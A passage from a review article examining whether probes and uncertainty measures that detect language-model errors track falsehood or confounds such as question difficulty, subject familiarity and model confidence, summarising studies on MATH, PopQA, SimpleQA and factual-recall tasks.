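Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, did this for three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from MATH and then judged whether its own solution was correct. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, on the model's internal activations when it gave its verdict, and compared them with the model's own score, the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

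Each MATH problem has one of five difficulty levels, so grouping the results for three models by level gave 15 groups of 419 to 1,298 problems. The probe had a higher AUROC than the judge's score in all 15, by 0.021 to 0.188. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.936, even though the share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%. Its advantage was therefore not confined to easy problems, and its performance did not depend on mixing difficulty levels.

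Comparing answers within a difficulty level is a weaker control than comparing answers to the same question, because problems at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a model's success rates within one level were spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A detector that scored each answer by its problem's success rate would have an AUROC of about 0.72 within that level, even though it used no information about the particular answer. The levels also reflect how hard the problems are for humans, not for the model.

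The probe could also have a positive margin over the judge's score in every group if it picked up differences in difficulty within a level better than the score did. A question-only baseline within each level would test this explanation more directly. Gulati and Wunder call the analysis descriptive and give no intervals for the separate levels.

### Does the signal come from the question or the answer?

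Another approach is to interfere with the model and see which information a probe's output depends on. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions.

Luo and colleagues mainly used attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information between chosen tokens. For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they stopped later tokens from attending to the key words "South Carolina" and "capital", then ran the probe again. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed between "correct" and "wrong", and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. Blocking random words of the question made little difference, so general disruption of the model does not explain the changes.

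They checked this division in two other ways:

- **Token patching.** They took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with one from another question. This makes the old answer wrong in most cases. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones.
- **Removing the question.** They gave the model only its earlier answer and applied the probe again. Scores shifted substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed nearly the same in answer-anchored ones.

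Luo and colleagues concluded that probes draw on two pathways. The question-anchored pathway carries information from the question to the answer, while the other uses evidence from the answer alone. Question-anchored cases had higher accuracy and involved better-known subjects. The researchers take this to mean that models rely on the question when they have the relevant knowledge and on patterns in their own answer when they lack it.

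The two pathways provide different evidence about whether a detector measures falsehood. Whether "Columbia" is correct depends on the question, since it is the capital of South Carolina but not of North Carolina. A verdict reached without using the question therefore cannot come from checking whether such a short answer is correct. It might reflect how common the answer is, or how confidently the model worded it. A longer answer could repeat enough of the question for a probe to check it as a statement.

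A question-anchored verdict could come from checking whether the answer fits the question or from the question's difficulty. Blocking "South Carolina" hides both what the question asks and how familiar the subject is. Token patching has the same weakness, because replacing a famous subject with an obscure one makes the answer wrong and also makes the question harder. Using an equally familiar subject instead would separate the two explanations.

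The sorting rule might also produce some of the pattern by itself. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe's score towards "wrong", answers already scored as wrong would stay that way and count as answer-anchored. Most of them would be wrong, because the probe is fairly accurate. Question-anchored answers would then be correct more often, even if there were only one pathway.

Some evidence favours a real distinction. A separate analysis, which measured how much attention to the question influenced the probe, found two clusters of cases instead of a continuous spread. Luo and colleagues also improved detection by training one probe for each pathway and weighting the two according to a third probe's prediction of the pathway. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, this raised the AUROC by 0.018 to 0.044 over a single probe on the four datasets. Combining two ordinary probes in the same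 way produced a smaller gain or none. However, these are pooled scores, so they do not show whether the method ranks answers to the same question any better.

### What still differs between two answers

Two answers to the same question can differ in many ways besides correctness. One attempt may commit to an answer early, as in the logic puzzles, or be much shorter, as in the two mathematics problems where Bulut's separate probes scored highest. The model may also give one answer far more often than the other.

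Answer frequency is the hardest of these to rule out, because it predicts correctness about as well as the probes do. Kirin found that a probe on the early reasoning did not measurably improve decisions about when to withhold an answer once several samples were finished and the baseline included their agreement.

One group of trivia questions in the experiment by Orgad and colleagues comes close to holding answer frequency fixed. On each of these questions, the model gave a right answer and a wrong answer at least 5 times each in 30 samples, and the two counts differed by no more than 5. For example, when asked which letter appears in none of the names of the 50 American states, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Q" 15 times and "X" 15 times.

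| Model | Majority vote correct | Probe's pick correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 50% | 78% |
| Llama3-8b | 53% | 66% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 46% | 60% |

In three of the four models, the probe did much better than the vote. An answer's frequency can't easily explain this, and neither can its overall probability, since the model samples answers roughly in proportion to their probability. This is probably the strongest evidence here that a probe can detect something about a particular answer beyond how often the model gives it.

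Even when answers to the same question are compared, a detector could be tracking the model's opinion rather than the truth. Gulati and Wunder raise this about their own probe. A model's judgement of an answer usually agrees with the answer key, so a probe trained on the key could learn to track either one. Finding out which it tracks requires cases where the two conflict, such as a wrong answer that the model calls correct when asked to check it.

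## Do detectors recognise familiar subjects rather than true answers?

A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong about someone it recognises very well. A detector that measured recognition would accept this wrong answer and flag a correct answer about a little-known person. Recognition can't explain the within-question results in the last section, where the subject stays the same. But most tests of detectors mix questions about famous and obscure subjects, and recognition could explain a good deal of those tests' results.

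### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how models complete prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Recall takes roughly three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden states for the name "Barack Obama" fill up with information associated with him.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry some of this information to the last token of the prompt.
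3. The model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for, here "Honolulu". Attention heads often do this too, so the last two steps overlap.

The extraction step is selective. When an attribute ranked first among all tokens in the attention output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state. Extraction also depends on the early enrichment. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's hidden states with those from earlier layers, the rate of successful extraction fell by up to half.

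None of these steps checks whether the answer is correct. If a model associates Obama more strongly with Chicago than with Honolulu, the same process could produce the wrong city. A detector that measured the strength of this process would then give the right and wrong answers similar scores.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

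h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, each a is that feature's strength for the current token, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token, and the active features often have a recognisable meaning.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then gave each feature a separation score:

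separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

To find features that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity, so a feature had to score well on all four to rank highly. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up song.

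To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its hidden states. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it refuse slightly less often, and removing the "unknown" direction from its weights made it refuse much less often. In one example, steering made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and in another it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

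The features also affect recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition therefore seems to help control how much information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt.

Ferrando and colleagues separately searched for features that predict wrong answers, leaving out questions that the model refused. The best feature in an earlier Gemma chat model predicted them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". They measured it before the model answered, so it may detect a missing fact rather than a false answer.

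### Recognising the name without having the fact

Recognition can also lead a model to answer when it should refuse. Researchers traced how features influence one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model seems to refuse by default. Any question put to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for known names and known answers suppress them.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines to answer by default because the name is unfamiliar. For Michael Jordan, known-answer features suppress this default and the model answers "Basketball". Strengthening those features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

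The same mechanism can lead to false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. For a less well-known researcher, it refused without any intervention. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not name a paper he had written, and it then guessed one that was plausible for his field.

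This account is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

### Errors with and without an association

Obama taught law in Chicago and began his political career there, so his name and the city often appear together in text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show how a single association can produce both true and false sentences. Its false example is that he was born in Chicago, and its true example is that he studied there. But he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the second example is also false and shows the same error.

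To find out whether detectors miss such errors, Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. To measure this dependence, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

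The threshold was the average shift for correct answers. Wrong answers with a shift above it are called associated hallucinations, or associated errors, and the rest are unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated.

Cheang and colleagues tested each detector separately on the two groups. Each test set contained 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, and they averaged the AUROCs over five random splits of the data. These are the results for LLaMA:

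| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses only page views, without the model or its answer. Page views separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the trained probes do, so a probe could get most of its score on these errors by detecting how famous the subject is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability are no better than guessing, and the best probe reaches only 0.69.

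An ordinary test would hide this weakness because most errors are unassociated. A single detector with both of the last-token probe's scores would have an AUROC of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89, on LLaMA's actual mix of errors.

### Obscure truths and famous falsehoods

Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by page views. The table shows LLaMA's answers in the lowest and highest groups.

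| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

A detector that used only popularity would flag every answer about the least popular subjects and pass every answer about the most popular ones. It would be right about 95% of the answers in the least popular group, but it would wrongly flag the 5% that are correct. In the most popular group, it would miss every error, and 48% of the answers there are wrong.

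False alarms are rare in the lowest group only because LLaMA gets so few of those questions right. If a model knew more about obscure people, the same detector would wrongly flag more of its correct answers, so the detector would get worse as the model improved. The missed errors matter more if users mostly ask about popular subjects, a concern Cheang and colleagues raise. Even in the highest group, though, most errors are unassociated, and a probe may still catch those.

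### How much of the result comes from the labels?

The sorting rule could produce some of this contrast by itself. Suppose wrong answers depended on the subject exactly as much as correct ones did, with the average in the middle of the range. Splitting the wrong answers at the average would still separate the strongly dependent ones (associated errors) from the weakly dependent ones (unassociated errors). A score that measured only this dependence, and treated more of it as a sign of correctness, would have an AUROC of 0.75 on the unassociated errors and 0.25 on the associated ones.

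Answer probability and popularity probably both rise with dependence on the subject, so part of the gap in their scores may come from the labels. But Cheang and colleagues trained the probes separately for each group. A probe trained on associated errors could learn that unusually strong dependence is a sign of error, and would then score 0.75 on them as well. The split alone therefore can't explain why the last-token probe did so much worse on associated errors. Its score of 0.69 is also not good evidence of a signal for truth, since dependence on the subject could account for it.

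Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee a strong effect from blocking attention, and they report several other checks. In one, corrupting the hidden states of the subject or of the last token changed the model's predictions much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors. The subject test is not fully independent of the labels, because information about the subject reaches the answer through the same attention they used to assign them.

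Other checks rely less on the labelling method:

- The subject's hidden states were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors.
- In LLaMA's last-token states, unassociated errors formed a separate cluster from correct answers, with a silhouette score of 0.40 (1 means clean separation and 0 means overlap). For associated errors the score was 0.002.
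- When the models answered each prompt five times, the consistency of their answers detected LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84 and its associated errors with 0.62.

The clustering result is the most persuasive of these checks because it concerns the hidden states that probes use and the difference is so large. But every check compares groups that the attention test created, so none fully removes the concern about selection.

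### Teaching a model to refuse

If a model's hidden states distinguished associated errors from correct answers, training should be able to teach the model to refuse the questions that lead to those errors. Cheang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning LLaMA on 1,000 questions to refuse and 1,000 to keep answering correctly. The questions to refuse were ones that had led to unassociated errors in one version and associated errors in the other.

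After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It was no more likely to refuse questions that led to associated errors (28%) than questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

Cheang and colleagues attribute this to associated errors having no common pattern. They fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, with one pass through the data, so training more weights or for longer might work better. But the same amount of training was enough for unassociated errors.

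### Planted associations

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea without using attention to sort the errors. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and planted links between surnames and attributes. A person's attribute was the one linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise it was random. They trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and kept others for testing.

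The detectors, including linear probes, got worse as ρ rose, and some that had worked well at ρ = 0 did badly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also trained models to reply "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. Stronger links made the models give this reply less often, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

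Wang and colleagues controlled the strength of the learned association, so their experiment gives direct evidence that such an association can disrupt detection. It is less clear how many of the missed cases were false, because at ρ = 0.9 a model's guess based on a linked surname is right at least nine times in ten, even for people who weren't in its training data.

Real models showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each question was associated with the model's most common answer by counting Wikipedia articles:

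overlap = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either.

For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest-overlap group. This resembles the Obama and Chicago example. However, nobody planted these associations, and questions with high and low overlap may differ in other ways, such as topic.

### Recognition comes before reliability

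A model can recognise a subject almost perfectly and still answer questions about it unreliably. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares recognition with reliability in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The questions had the form "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." They covered athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category.

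Brzezinka trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and also tried measures that need no training. One of these is based on how concentrated the activity is among the neurons in a layer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (a₁² + a₂² + …), and concentration = p₁² + p₂² + ….

If four neurons are equally active, each p is 1/4 and the concentration is 1/4. If only one is active, the concentration is 1. Brzezinka expected activity to be more concentrated when a model recalls a known subject than when it makes something up.

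For athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had another language model judge them. The table compares the probe's AUROC for distinguishing famous athletes from invented ones with the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom all five answers passed. The strict judge required factual correctness, while the lenient one allowed harmless omissions and answers that were cut off.

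| Model size | Famous or invented? (AUROC) | All answers correct, strict | All answers correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's hidden states distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet by the strict standard the model was not reliable about any famous athlete. A detector that passed familiar names would therefore pass nearly all of the model's wrong answers about them. In one typical error, the model credited the footballer Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

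The probe also separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones, with scores of at least 0.998, so it was not just reacting to strange spellings. But telling famous people from invented ones is an easy test, so a near-perfect score does not show that recognition has stopped improving as models get larger. The counts of correct answers also depend on judgments from one model family, Anthropic's Claude, and the strict judge sometimes failed answers because they were cut off.

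Brzezinka then tried to predict which famous athletes the models would describe correctly, with inconsistent results. The probe reached 0.93 for the largest model, but only nine athletes in that comparison had wrong answers. The smallest model's probe scored 0.58 in the most evenly balanced comparison, which had 23 wrong answers and 19 correct ones. With so few athletes, choosing the best of dozens of layers can produce a high score by luck.

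Another measure, the variety of meanings among the five sampled answers, predicted correctness better, with scores of up to 0.87. But that test included the obscure and invented athletes, so recognising the name would help there too. The result does not show that this measure is a better guide to correctness among famous athletes.

The Bielik models hardly ever acted on their ability to recognise names. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, most of them obscure or invented, they refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B was given the same prompts and still refused many of them. It refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and seven of the famous ones.

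### What labels for invented names reward

Some detectors are designed to look for invented names. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors meant to flag false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. To label the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in a reply and marked it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

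On long factual replies by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, which rose to 0.90 when small weights added to the model were also fine-tuned. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled replies, had an AUROC of 0.71.

The labels partly reflect how obscure a subject is. Obeso and colleagues count both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. If a search finds nothing about a real but obscure person, that person gets the same label as an invented one, and the probe learns to flag both. Wrongly flagging a true statement about an obscure subject would then count as a success in both training and testing.

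To check the labels, Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 729 of 904 errors (80.6%), but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as hallucinated. If one item in five were wrong and these rates held, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be on correct items. The labels might be less accurate for obscure subjects, because the subjects of Wikipedia passages are easy to look up.

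False statements about famous subjects pose the opposite problem. "Obama was born in Chicago" names a real person and a real city, and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for such errors. Their labels still cover some of them, because the labelling system sometimes marks a whole phrase when it can't attribute the error to a single name.

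The detectors also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, so they don't depend much on how the writing model recalled its facts. They may work because the model reading the text doesn't recognise an invented name, or because it has stored facts that show the claim is wrong. Larger models made better detectors, which fits both explanations because larger models recognise more names and store more facts.

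Familiarity with names does not easily explain the linear probe's score of 0.86 on MATH with Llama-3.3-70B, because MATH answers contain few names. But this is a pooled score, so question difficulty could contribute to it. Obeso and colleagues also scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, which tends to make long solutions more likely to be flagged.

The researchers tested a practical use of the detector by stopping the model and having it decline to answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in errors also removed about half of the correct answers. If the detector partly measures familiarity, many of those lost answers would be about obscure subjects, where users are least likely to know the answer themselves.

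## Do detectors miss the errors a model is confident about?

Many of the associated errors in the last section were confident errors, meaning wrong answers that a model gives high probability or repeats when asked again. Uncertainty depends on how a model spreads its probability over possible answers, so it can be low even when the model's answer is false. But uncertainty and falsity often go together, so a detector that measured only uncertainty could do well on an ordinary test and still miss most confident errors.

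### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure is token probability, usually the probability that the model gives to the first token of its answer. Entropy takes account of the alternatives as well:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one possible next token. Entropy is zero if a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

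Both measures depend on wording. "Sydney" and "It is Sydney" begin with different tokens but give the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this problem. The method samples several answers, uses a second language model to group the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" five times, "It is Sydney" three times and "Canberra" twice. Using natural logarithms, the entropy over the three wordings is about 1.03. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.50. If the model answered "Sydney" all ten times, the semantic entropy would be 0, the lowest possible value, even though every answer would be wrong.

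Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. Kossen, Han and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid this extra computation. They measured semantic entropy by sampling, then trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether it would be high or low. Training data is easy to collect because this needs no answer key, but the labels therefore don't record whether answers are correct. The model that always says "Sydney" would get the label "low entropy", and so would a model that always says "Canberra". However well such a probe predicts semantic entropy, it can detect errors only to the extent that errors coincide with uncertainty.

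Probes trained on right and wrong answers do not have this limit built in, though they could still end up measuring uncertainty.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A confident error might reflect a false belief the model learned in training. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that false beliefs could not explain. They began with trivia and web-search questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one generated by choosing the most probable token at each step and five by random sampling.

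Simhi and colleagues then put the same questions after a short scene. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a hard test, tries his best to answer. They kept the questions the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

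An answer counted as certain if its certainty was above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers still counted as certain. Instruction-tuned models made a larger share of their errors with high certainty. With the child prompt, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

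These errors also recur on the same questions across prompts more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia, 36% of the questions that led to a confident error under at least one of the two prompts did so under both. The overlap was 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

But some of the confident errors may be correct answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives six examples, and at least two are doubtful. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", the standard term, but the answer key has "biodiversity". Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, it named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake, but the key has June Lockhart, from the original series. Models are often confident in correct answers that the key marks as wrong, so a faulty key inflates the count of confident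 errors. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors with rules that looked for synonyms and close spellings, but those rules cannot recognise a different correct answer. Other examples are clearly wrong. In one, a model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts errors by knowledge as well as certainty:

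| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model can give the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model cannot | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

As before, a model counts as knowing a fact if it answers correctly all six times, and as not knowing it if it never does. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between. The prompts now included ordinary requests and appeals for accuracy. When told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

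Depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt, models gave wrong answers to 4–14% of the questions they knew, and 9–43% of these errors were confident. Confident errors therefore made up at most about 6% of the known questions. They are rare, but a check for uncertainty would miss them.

A model that answers a question correctly six times under one prompt can produce the fact, but may not know it firmly. *HACK* uses steering to test whether known and unknown questions differ. It shifts the outputs of 48 attention heads from their average for wrong answers towards their average for right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The two groups therefore differ, although steering might work better on known questions only because the right answer was already almost as likely as the wrong one.

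Testing a model only on facts it is known to have also helps control for question difficulty. Linear probes trained to separate errors from correct answers under one type of prompt lost less than five points under the others. The model had answered every question in this test correctly six times, so difficulty varied much less than in an ordinary test. The model may still have been easier to lead into error on some questions than on others.

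There is only modest evidence that probes catch confident errors. *HACK* reports that existing methods can do well on average but fail disproportionately on these errors, and that a probe trained to catch them beat the general methods by 1% to 5%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested only methods based on certainty, which by definition miss any error where the model's certainty is above their cutoff.

### Sorting questions by how consistent the answers are

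Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a probe with entropy on different types of error. They gave three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity, and allowed them to reply "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer, using the most probable tokens, and five sampled ones. Sadeghi and Becker then sorted the wrong main answers as follows:

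| Category | Other answers | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable error | At least one of the five is right | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain error | None is right, and at most two repeat the main answer | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident error | None is right, and at least four repeat the main answer | 259 | 83 | 576 |

Wrong answers that the model repeated exactly three times formed a separate group. So did refusals, which made up 57% to 78% of the main answers.

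The probe read the end of the prompt. Its training labels recorded whether any of the six answers was right. Refusals made up 68% to 92% of the questions with no right answer, so the probe mostly learned to separate questions the model would refuse from questions it could answer. Sadeghi and Becker compared the probe with the entropy of the first answer token.

Entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. This comparison favours entropy because the categories are defined by how often the model repeats itself, which is close to what entropy measures. The probe had learned a different task. In Llama and Gemma, it was better than entropy at separating reachable errors from other wrong answers, but it scored only 0.61 to 0.64, and there were few reachable errors to test on. The probe's advantage was clearer when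 the comparison included refusals.

An error detector has to tell confident errors apart from correct answers, but neither comparison includes correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker included them in another analysis, where they set an entropy cutoff that about 10% of correct answers exceed and counted how many errors also exceeded it. They also steered the models towards refusing by adding the average difference between questions with no right answer and questions with at least one. The ranges cover the three models.

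| Main answer | Above the entropy cutoff | Rise in refusals after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 63–88% | 18–44 points |
| Confident error | 22–41% | 2–5 points |
| Correct | About 10% | 1–7 points |

Entropy thus misses most confident errors, although they exceed the cutoff more often than correct answers do. Steering affected confident errors about as little as it affected correct answers. One explanation is that the models' hidden states hardly distinguish the two. Another is that any answer a model strongly favours is hard to change. The second is supported by the fact that uncertain errors changed more easily than confident ones even when Sadeghi and Becker steered in a random direction, although the effect was much smaller.

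### Errors inserted into the text

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) appears to show that probes catch almost every error that confidence misses. In the study, a program generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, along with the correct result of each step. It then made corrupted versions by replacing one result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1, multiplying by ten or using the wrong unit. The model read the earlier steps as if it had written them, and continued from there.

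Goel and colleagues trained linear probes to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones. They compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty as it continued, such as entropy. They also tested whether the probe's score predicted failure, defined as a wrong final answer to a problem the model solved when the context was clean. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Finding the inserted error: probe | Finding it: best uncertainty measure | Predicting failure: probe |
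|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The models' stated confidence did not help either. It was almost always near the top or bottom of the scale, and the answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

These results do not show that probes can detect a model's own confident errors, because a program wrote the errors and the models only received them as input, as with the false sentences that Azaria and Mitchell used. A model can also be confident about its next step whether or not an earlier line is right, so uncertainty measures would be expected to miss the corruption, as they did.

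Question difficulty can't explain the probes' success, since each problem appeared in both a clean and a corrupted version. But the two versions contain different numbers, which a probe could use to tell them apart. When Goel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole text, a probe on layer 0 scored about 0.91. Layer 0 holds only the word embeddings, so the probe could detect much of the corruption from the tokens alone.

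Goel and colleagues point out that a probe on the last token scores exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and much more at layer 1, and infer that the signal comes from the model's computation. But we would expect a score of 0.5 at layer 0 if every prompt ended with the same token. Layer 1 can add information from earlier tokens, including superficial clues about the numbers.

Another of their tests gives better evidence for a general signal. They trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, and it always scored above 0.91. It scored between 0.916 and 0.992 on results that were off by one, which should be hard to spot from size or units. The probe could still be using a shortcut, because the program drew its prices and percentages from fixed lists. If many of the correct results are round numbers, the probe may flag a result like 201 because it isn't round.

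The near-chance scores for predicting failure are also hard to interpret. In ordinary mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems when the context was clean. Most problems were ones a model gets wrong with both clean and corrupted contexts, and the definition counts these as non-failures. Even a perfect detector of wrong final answers would therefore score only modestly above chance. The probe had also learned to give nearly every corrupted context a high score, which leaves little variation in its scores for predicting anything else. A probe trained to predict failure might do better.

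Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the step before the one the probe flagged. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of the corrupted cases, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve. Apparently, the inserted error was often not what kept the model from reaching the right answer. A probe can detect wrong lines in a text very well and still be of little use for predicting whether the final answer is wrong.

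### Which errors each detector can catch

"Hallucination" covers errors with different causes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word should apply only to confident errors, meaning wrong answers that express no doubt in words. Such answers need not have high probability, since a model can state a wild guess without hedging. Of 91 recent papers with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the authors. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

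Their classification depends on what happens when the question is put in other ways, using up to 30 paraphrases and several instructions and sampling settings:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version gets the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but the model expresses doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, stated without doubt.

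The proportions depend heavily on the instructions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they also invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Semantic illusions made up a little over 60% of the errors in both cases.

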